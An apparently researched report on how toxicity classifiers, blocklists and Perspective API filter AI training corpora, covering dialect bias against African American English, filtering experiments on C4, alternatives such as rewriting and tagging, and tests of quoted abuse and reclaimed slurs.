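The last column falls as the model's confidence rises, whereas it would rise if the model worked well on web pages. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. A word-based model would give such lists very high scores. A list of rappers contains almost none of the ordinary words that pull the score towards the middle when a person writes in the dialect. The model also mislabelled other varieties as the dialect, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

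When each row is weighted by its number of documents, the judges found the dialect in about 42% of the texts. But the table covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents in C4 that the model labelled as African American English. The label is the most likely of four varieties, so its probability can be well below 0.5, and the judges read no texts from that range. They also didn't look for pages in the dialect that the model had missed, so the true share of African American English in C4 could be lower or higher than 0.07%.

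When a dialect label is often wrong, the removal rate for labelled pages can differ greatly from the rate for pages actually in the dialect. Suppose 1,000 pages are labelled as African American English, only 400 of them are in the dialect, and a blocklist removes 420 of the 1,000. The removed pages could include all 400 in the dialect, or none if they were all mislabelled lists of song titles. The 42% removal rate for labelled pages is therefore compatible with any rate for the dialect from 0% to 100%.

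Other evidence from the same paper makes the second possibility very unlikely. The judges found the dialect more often in texts the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept, so at least in the range they checked, real dialect pages were removed at a higher rate than mislabelled ones. A separate program searched for 17 grammatical features, and all were less frequent in C4 after the blocklist was applied. Leaving out "is", the most common feature beforehand, became much rarer. So Dodge and colleagues were right that the blocklist disproportionately removes the dialect, but nobody knows what share of African American English writing it removed.

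The evidence for the "13 of 16" result is weaker. The test used texts with scores of 0.8 or higher, a range in which the judges had found the dialect in only 23% to 31% of the C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the texts in the test weren't in African American English, and many of those were probably keyword lists, which a quality filter is supposed to reject. This is a guess, because the judges didn't read any RedPajama-v2 texts, but RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered and so is unlikely to contain fewer keyword lists than C4.

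### What remained in C4 after the blocklist

The judges' other answers show that removing less text isn't enough. For texts that contained the dialect, they also rated whether a language model should ever generate the text and whether the text reinforced stereotypes. Of those still in C4 after the blocklist was applied, they considered 28.9% inappropriate to generate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many of these got past the blocklist because they spelled a listed word differently or replaced some of its letters with asterisks. Both shares were higher before the blocklist was applied, so it did remove some of the text it was meant to remove.

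The three judges agreed little on these two questions, with a kappa of 0.19 for appropriateness and about zero for stereotypes. The percentages therefore reflect their differing opinions, and three other judges might answer quite differently. The researchers deliberately left the terms undefined because they wanted the judges' own views.

The judges agreed much more on whether a text seemed to come from a native speaker (0.62). They thought 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features probably did not. Most of those looked machine-written to them, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements or from forum users exaggerating it. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since people in an earlier study thought 21% of genuine human-written texts in the dialect were unnatural or not human. Song lyrics are also common. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled African American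 English shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics, although a run that short will sometimes match by coincidence.

A model trained on more of this material would see more of the dialect, but much of it would be parody, advertising and song. That could teach the model a caricature, as the title *Data Caricatures* suggests. However, the judges considered what a model should write, not what it should be able to understand. A text full of swearing might be a bad answer from a chatbot but still help the model understand someone who talks that way. *Data Caricatures* recommends choosing sources together with people who speak the dialect, which takes far more work than changing a threshold.

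### The dialect check in Dolma

Dolma's developers checked their toxicity classifier for dialect bias. They collected comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular places, kept the countries with more than 50,000 comments, and compared how often the classifier labeled each country's comments toxic. The rates for any two countries differed by less than 5% at every threshold. They concluded that there was "little to no bias".

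They call the country forums a "crude proxy" for dialect, and it hardly works for African American English, because its speakers would be a small part of the American forums. Suppose that 3% of the American comments are in the dialect, and that the classifier flags 10% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 5.15% of all American comments, so it would easily pass this check despite flagging the dialect twice as often.

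*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that language-identification tools are more likely to mistake African American English for a foreign language. A page that fails language identification never reaches the toxicity classifier. Dolma's developers tested their language filter on written and spoken English from nine countries, and it recognized every document as English. But that collection is also organized by country, so the test doesn't show how well the filter recognizes African American English in particular.

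*Data Caricatures* later tested Dolma's toxicity classifier and found that it gave lower scores to the texts labelled African American English. But given what the judges found in C4, that test can't settle the matter either. A better test would compare texts from known speakers of the dialect with similar texts from other Americans, and have people who know the dialect decide which ones are actually toxic.

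### Newer classifiers and language models as judges

Recent tests of other classifiers suggest that dialect bias persists, but not always in the same direction. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a neural classifier trained on the same Jigsaw comments as Dolma's classifier. It gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 tweets in standard American English. The dialect labels again came from the tweet-based model, which should be more reliable on tweets than on web pages. Ghimire counted every tweet as harmless when calculating false positives, but acknowledges that some probably were not.

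Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite prompts for image generators in five dialects, so they didn't need to guess a text's dialect. One small open classifier flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was unchanged for Indian English and lower for Jamaican English. To test whether the classifier was reacting to unfamiliar text in general, they added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model measured about as much change as in the dialect rewrites, but this barely changed the false positive rate.

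OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 26.9% of the harmful ones in African American English, against 30.0% in standard English. As a corpus filter, it would miss harmful text slightly more often in African American English than in standard English.

Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier. When all its training examples were in standard English, its false positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the examples were in dialect, the difference fell below 0.2 points. This supports the idea that the classifier makes these errors because it was trained on too few ordinary examples. But the fix may have been unusually easy here, because the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and no native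 speakers checked them.

A large language model with a written policy might do better than a classifier trained only on labelled comments, since it has read far more of the dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three fairly small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including ten English dialects that a program produced by rewriting standard English. On average, the models scored 96% on "dialectal consistency", but their ratings agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time.

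The first figure measures how close a model's accuracy on a dialect is to its accuracy on the standard variety. This offers limited reassurance, because a model can be equally accurate on both while making different mistakes. If it wrongly passed 50 of 100 statements in standard English and wrongly flagged 50 of the same 100 in a dialect, its consistency would be perfect. A useful test for a filter would report false positives and false negatives separately for each dialect, as Kim and colleagues did. The three models are also well behind those a developer would choose at the end of 2026.

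Tests on related tasks give some reason for caution about larger models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American English, and they often scored the White Mainstream English version higher. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested how well models detect emotions. The best performers, including a GPT model, falsely detected anger and disgust more often when a text was in the dialect, and falsely detected joy less often. A language model that mistakes the dialect for anger could easily misapply even a carefully written policy against hostile language.

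## Perspective API as a corpus filter, and its effect on trained models

Perspective API, the classifier that gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity in language-model research for most of the past decade. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and will switch it off on 31 December 2026. The service gives each text it receives a score between 0 and 1. Developers have used these scores to delete text from training corpora, and researchers have used them to grade what trained models write. Several teams have also trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered text, which provides direct evidence of how the filter affects a model, a question that Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 left open.

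### A definition written for comment sections

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Jigsaw trained Perspective on millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, according to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024). The service was free and fast, and Google's name gave it credibility. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers filtered training text with it in 29 of those papers and evaluated language models with it in 61.

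The definition suits comment sections, where moderators want to keep people talking, better than web corpora, which include novels and court judgments that have no discussion to leave. It also concerns tone, so it can't separate depiction, endorsement and instruction. Even for online discussion, the assumption that rudeness drives people away is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on those feeds.

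Human raters have trouble applying the definition to depictions of harm. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues adapted Jigsaw's annotation instructions and had people rate text written by language models. The raters were unsure whether to count neutral reporting on war or crime as toxic, or text that quotes something toxic, even to disagree with it. Jigsaw's own annotators were labelling online comments and may have met fewer such cases, but a classifier can't learn a consistent rule for news and quotation from inconsistent labels.

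### How the service arrives at a score

Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its annotation scheme required only one of the two. Annotators could therefore label a cheerful comment full of swearing "toxic", even though nobody would leave over it.

The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or about eighty words, and Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention this. A developer who submits whole pages is therefore filtering them by their opening lines, and could reject an essay because it begins by quoting an insult or keep a page that turns abusive in its third paragraph. Mendu and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting pages into short pieces.

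The meaning of the score itself is easy to mistake. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic, and hardly any corpus looks like that. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities on such a set. If a share π of a corpus is toxic, a page with score *s* is then toxic with probability

*s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)).

The results for a hypothetical corpus in which 2% of pages are toxic are very different from the scores.

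| Perspective score | Chance that the page is toxic |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 28% |

A page with a score of 0.9 is still about five times as likely to be acceptable as toxic. A filter also removes pages that score above its threshold, so the removed pages as a group would be toxic somewhat more often than the row for the threshold suggests. Welbl and colleagues call the scores calibrated, while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. These descriptions are compatible if the scores are calibrated for an even mix of toxic and acceptable pages, since the text that developers filter never has that mix.

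Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without giving users a way to request the old version. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. Jigsaw had good reason to update the model, because slurs and slang change, but two teams that filtered the same corpus at the same threshold in different years may have removed quite different text.

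Some of the errors affect particular groups. Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. The classifier had learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse, much as other classifiers have learned to associate African American English with it. Later studies found that Perspective often flags reclaimed slurs and misses hostility expressed in civil language.

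Perspective's scores also depend on language. When Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets barely changed after translation, so translation alone doesn't explain the drop. A developer who used one threshold for a multilingual corpus would probably delete far more German than English.

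Hartmann and colleagues caution that outsiders know a great deal about Perspective's errors partly because Jigsaw was unusually open, and that closed competitors may be no better. Jigsaw published the "I am a gay man" result itself and then ran a public competition on the problem. It also released training data and documentation that commercial providers usually keep private.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

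Perspective's errors are harder to notice when one team uses it both to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model. If Perspective overestimates the toxicity of harmless pages about gay people, the filter deletes many of those pages, and the model trained on the rest writes about gay people less often and less well. Perspective then gives the model a better toxicity grade because its output contains fewer of the harmless passages that Perspective would have scored too high.

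Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in a position paper that reports no experiments. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind had produced some of the evidence five years earlier. They filtered their training text with Perspective because it most closely matched their automatic test, which also used Perspective. Unlike most teams at the time, they then had people check the results.

### DeepMind's experiment with C4

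Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, from which Google had already removed 30 million documents using a blocklist. They trained one model on all of the remaining text and three others after removing every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, respectively. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each benchmark prompt, and the team counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5. The team also tested general ability with LAMBADA, which involves predicting a word from a long passage.

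| Perspective threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, other prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 34.9% |

Filtering reduced toxic output, and human raters agreed that the filtered models produced less of it. But the filtering thresholds were very strict. Only 0.6% of the documents in C4 scored 0.5 or more, so nearly all of the 15% that the mildest filter removed had scores below 0.5, meaning Perspective rated them more likely acceptable than toxic. Welbl and colleagues say that a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 is advisable for moderating comments.

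With the strictest filter, the model predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. The damage was greatest on the kind of text the filter had removed. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 7% on documents that scored below 0.1 and by 34% on those that scored 0.5 or more. Some of the general damage may come from training on a smaller variety of documents. A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would help separate this effect from that of removing high-scoring text.

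Checking the model's output worked better than filtering its training text. The team let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated very unlikely to be toxic, or the one it rated least likely to be toxic if none qualified. By the same measure as in the table, toxic output fell to 31% for toxic prompts and 5% for the others. This method takes extra computation whenever the model writes, but doesn't require deleting anything from the corpus.

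The human ratings also show this circularity. People judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic when they came from a strongly filtered model. With the strongest measures, most of the high-scoring continuations were false positives. A description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and considered 32% false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Further gains on the automatic test could then have come largely from the model avoiding the word "gay".

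The result for dialect was similar. When the strictly filtered model continued tweets in African American English, Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of them, against 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. The human scores come from only 100 samples per group and the difference is well within the margin of error, but they give no sign that the model wrote more toxic text after the African American English tweets.

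The filter also made the models worse at predicting text about some groups. The model trained on unfiltered text did equally well on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about actresses. Among four ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

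These differences may understate the harm, because average loss can barely change even when a filter greatly changes what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on a model's output. If the filter lets flagged texts through with probability ε, loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most (−ln ε)/*n*. With ε at one in a hundred million and a text of 500 tokens, the rise is below 0.04. Such a filter could almost completely stop a model from writing about actresses while barely changing its loss on sentences about them. The researchers recommend the same caution with filters on training text, so a small difference in loss shouldn't be taken as evidence of fairness, even though a large one is evidence of bias.

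### Minority identities and dialect in GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found similar harm with other methods. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) less toxic after pretraining. One was further training on comments labelled non-toxic. The other three used a classifier or a second model to steer or select the output.

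They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". To test dialect, they compared pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American English and white-aligned English, so differences in subject can't explain the result. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the white-aligned ones. With another steering method at an extreme setting, the ratio was almost 400.

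Crowd workers then compared continuations from the treated models with those of the original GPT-2. The treated models did worse when the prompt was in African American English, most of all at staying on topic. Further training on non-toxic text, which is closest to corpus filtering, was the only one of the four methods that didn't reduce fluency.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels attached to the Jigsaw comments, which all their methods relied on, and cite the kind of bias that Sap and colleagues had found in labeled tweets. None of this work tested a pretraining filter directly, but it makes it less likely that the losses Welbl and colleagues measured were specific to one model.

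### Generating toxicity and recognising it

A model that has seen little abuse may also be bad at recognising it, which matters if the model is used as a moderator. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, for which they trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They took a version of C4 without the blocklist and removed documents that scored above a Perspective threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3.

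Models trained on more strictly filtered text generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. The team had trained each model further on examples of toxic and acceptable text before testing it, but this didn't make up for what the corpus lacked. The model that identified toxic text best was trained on a corpus with the *least* toxic documents removed.

Answers to ordinary questions also got slightly worse. The researchers compared the toxicity filter with a quality filter, which removes pages that don't look like books, Wikipedia or a few selected websites.

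| What the filter removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stricter filter | 73% | +1.2% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the toxicity filter may have done harm just by reducing the amount of text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stricter quality filter removed slightly more text and still improved the answers. The high-toxicity documents were probably useful, since they were 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document and had higher estimated quality than low-toxicity documents. The changes are small, though, and the team had the resources to train each version only once.

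This study also used Perspective to score the toxicity of model output, so those scores have the same weakness as DeepMind's automatic test. The scores for toxicity identification and question answering don't depend on Perspective, because they come from datasets with their own labels. Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining should aim to produce models that recognise toxicity, and that developers can reduce toxic output later.

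The two C4 experiments also show that a threshold doesn't by itself determine how much a filter removes. In Welbl and colleagues' C4, 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more, but a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the text from Longpre and colleagues' version. The blocklist probably accounts for much of this difference, since it had already removed 21% of the text before Welbl and colleagues began. Toxic documents are also longer, so they make up a larger share of text than of documents. Unannounced changes to Perspective may have contributed too, but nobody can now tell how much.

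### Adding abuse on purpose

None of these experiments put a filtered model through the further training used to make a chatbot. A filter might reduce toxic output in a freshly trained model but make little difference, or even do harm, after that training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding abusive text to the training data. They suspected that later training mostly suppresses toxic behaviour without removing it. This fits an earlier finding in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where a model trained further on non-toxic text still produced toxic text when prompted.

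Their argument starts from the way a model represents concepts internally. In a common simplified picture, each concept corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|,

where *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction shares nothing with any other and 1 if it coincides with another. When "toxic" overlaps heavily with some unrelated concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages the unrelated concept.

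In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, the largest overlap between two patterns can't be lower than 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. By analogy, a corpus with almost no abuse might leave a model with a muddled representation of abuse.

The researchers then trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for extreme abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, increased 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and trained each version twice. They tried to make the trained models less toxic by several methods, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They tested the models on a sample of the web prompts from the earlier benchmark and on prompts from ToxiGen,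 a set of statements about minority groups. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100.

| 4chan share and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | Web prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10%, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0%, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
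| 10%, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, as expected. With weak steering, it became clearly less toxic than the other model, at almost the same loss. The strong-steering results are less useful because a loss of 3.23 means the model has become much worse at ordinary text. The effect peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and weakened at higher proportions.

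Most developers don't use steering to make chatbots polite, so the mixed results for other methods matter more in practice. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 10% model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen prompts and the clean model scored 38.9. After training on good example answers alone, they scored 37.6 and 39.3, a difference of little practical importance.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter out toxic text, because their models were small and trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. The text they added from 4chan was also real abuse, which almost any filter is supposed to catch, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from wrongly deleting novels, news or testimony. Such texts show a model what abuse looks like too, and they usually indicate how other people see it. It would be well worth repeating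 the experiment with quoted and condemned abuse in place of 4chan.

### Rewriting and tagging instead of deleting

Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. Li and colleagues retested two such methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One adds Perspective's score to each training text, for example "toxicity: 0.1", and the other begins each text with a sentence labeling the text as toxic or non-toxic. The developer then begins prompts to the trained model with the label for non-toxic text.

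On ToxiGen prompts, these methods reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0, compared with 32.1 for a clean model prompted to be respectful. On the web prompts they barely helped, scoring 28.3 and 30.1 against 31.0. The labels can only be as accurate as the scores they are based on, but a wrong label does less damage than a wrong deletion because the page stays in the training data.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters using several alternatives to deleting unsafe text. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 with language models and a smaller classifier rather than Perspective, and their written rating prompt covers far more than rudeness. A language model then rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as educational text. It turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and those conversations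 into short moral lessons. The team also inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text, making up 5% of its length. The model learns where the marker tends to appear, and a program can then steer its output away from passages where the marker becomes likely.

The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Right after ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly all of these requests. The models began to differ when the team trained them further on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

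| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | about 8% |

Deleting everything with a score above 0 made the model somewhat less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model was never trained on unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the filter also changed the mix of subjects in the corpus, and a five-point difference between two models could partly be chance. The larger improvements came from adding refusals, lessons and markers. They show that a developer can teach safe behaviour early, but not whether deletion does harm.

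Rewriting also changes a page's factual content. One of the paper's examples is an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which is clearly a depiction. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of "some people hanging from trees". The excerpt printed in the paper explains that lynching was wrong, but omits the place, the date and the number of victims, and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. A model trained only on such versions might learn that lynching was wrong but little about what happened. The team's benchmark scores suggest little general loss of knowledge, but the benchmarks may not cover the Duluth lynchings.

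### Why the experiments disagree

Experiments with Perspective scores give consistent results for models that have had no further treatment after pretraining. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues found that less toxic text in the corpus led to less toxic output, and Li and colleagues found that more toxic text led to more toxic output. Results diverge when developers treat the model after pretraining, and the effect of filtering then depends on the method they use. A filter that looks helpful in an untreated model can look harmful after steering and make almost no difference after training on example answers.

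The studies also measure safety differently. Perspective measures rude language, while Maini and colleagues counted compliance with harmful requests. A model can comply politely or swear while refusing. Compliance also doesn't mean that the answer would work. This may be why the results of *Safety Pretraining* differ from those of Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who removed information about weapons and found that the model knew less about them. A model can't easily explain a procedure it has never read about, but it may still try when someone asks. Filtering out instructions can therefore make sense even if filtering out rude language doesn't.

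The studies also removed or added different text. Perspective removed some abuse from C4 along with much harmless writing, the blocklist had already changed one of the two versions, and 4chan consists largely of abuse. None of the teams varied depictions of harm separately from endorsements of it, so a developer can't learn from their results whether it would be enough to keep the news reports, novels and condemnations and delete the rest.

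### After the shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and is offering no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers against those scores. The team has also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

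The replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation says that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI decides its categories and can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Guard models such as Llama Guard let developers write their own definition of harm, so developers can at least instruct them to allow news reports and quotations. But developers with different prompts will measure different things, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the prompt and exact model version with their results. They also want any successor to use as input who is speaking, who the target is and what was said before, and to report when that information is missing.

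## Quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs

Some people repeat an insult to condemn it, and some use a slur for themselves and their friends without hostility. Neither use is an attack, but a filter that relies on vocabulary will probably delete both. Text that quotes abuse usually contains evidence that it is harmless, even if only a phrase like "my cousin said it", and a better classifier can learn to detect that evidence. With a reclaimed slur, the evidence is often the author's identity, which a filter seldom receives.

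### Hateful and harmless sentences in pairs

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of short sentences for identifying the specific errors a hate-speech classifier makes. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that when people quote someone to call that person out, "that will get picked up by the system".

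Of the 29 tests, 18 use hateful sentences and 11 use acceptable ones. The researchers wrote each acceptable sentence by slightly changing a hateful one, such as "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A classifier that has only learned which words are bad will get one sentence in each pair wrong. The researchers produced most of the sentences by filling templates with slurs or the names of seven groups, such as Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team dropped the doubtful ones, leaving 3,728 with an average length of nine words.

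The researchers tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a neural language model from Google, trained on the two sets of tweets in which Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias. The other two were commercial classifiers, Perspective's "identity attack" score and Two Hat's moderation service, SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences each classified correctly.

| Test | BERT, first tweet set | BERT, second tweet set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
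|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hateful use of slurs | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
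| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective wrongly flagged about five in six of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. SiftNinja made far fewer of these errors, but only because it flagged few sentences overall, including few of the hateful ones. Yet it flagged more than 80% of the reclaimed slurs.

All four classifiers let nearly all the harmless swearing through, which a blocklist can't do. But they show no sign of having learned to tell reclaimed slurs from hateful ones, since each flagged the reclaimed slurs at least as often. The two tests may not cover the same slurs, so this doesn't mean that the classifiers had the distinction backwards.

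The results for single slurs suggest that training labels matter a lot. The BERT model trained on the first tweet set classified 89.5% of reclaimed uses of the N-word correctly, while the one trained on the second set got them all wrong. Röttger and colleagues had counted the first set's "offensive" label as not hateful, and annotators may well have given that label to most tweets containing the word. If so, the first model had learned to classify the word as not hateful, rather than to recognize reclamation. It also got every reclaimed use of "queer" wrong.

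These sentences are very short and designed to be difficult, so the scores show a weakness but not how often it affects real pages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A developer filtering a multilingual corpus can use it to check for errors on counterspeech, but not on reclaimed slurs.

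### Telling use from mention

Gligorić and colleagues ran a more realistic test of quotation, using existing collections of harmful statements paired with replies that rebut them. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, came from both social media and recruited writers. A typical pair consists of the claim that Jews are "born greedy" and a reply that traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest word sequence shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators read a sample of 160 texts and confirmed that the statements used the harmful language and the replies only mentioned it.

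The researchers gave the models two tasks. The first was to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. The second was to decide whether the text was hateful (or, for the other pairs, misinformation), with a prompt that didn't bring up use and mention. Only OpenAI's models did the first task. These are the results for hate speech.

| Model | Mentions mistaken for use | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hate speech missed |
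|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | not tested | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack | not tested | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | not tested | 24.4% | 77.8% |

The percentages in the last two columns are consistent with samples of 90 texts each. GPT-4's 8.9% would then be eight replies, and small differences between models mean little.

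Perspective's identity-attack score wrongly flagged 21% of the expert replies, compared with 84% of HateCheck's short condemnations that quote hate. Jigsaw's retraining of the model may explain part of the difference. The expert replies also give reasons and facts, so the hateful phrase they repeat is a smaller part of the text. In "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful", the phrase is nearly half. Some filters, such as Dolma's, score one sentence at a time, so the text they score is more like the HateCheck sentences even when the whole page is like an expert reply.

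Gligorić and colleagues then checked whether the first kind of error leads to the second. Across both subjects, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had mistaken for use, and 4.5% of the rest. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from misinformation, where the rates were 16.0% and 4.2%. For hate speech they were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The link also doesn't prove that one error causes the other, since a subtle reply might be hard for the model on both tasks.

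GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors varied by target group. It wrongly flagged 14.2% of the replies to hate against Jews but only 0.4% of the replies to hate against migrants. It also caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jews but only 54% of those about migrants, which is roughly the pattern a lower threshold for texts about Jews would produce. For disabled people, the same model caught 96% of the hateful statements and flagged only 4% of the replies, so a high catch rate doesn't have to come with many wrongly flagged replies.

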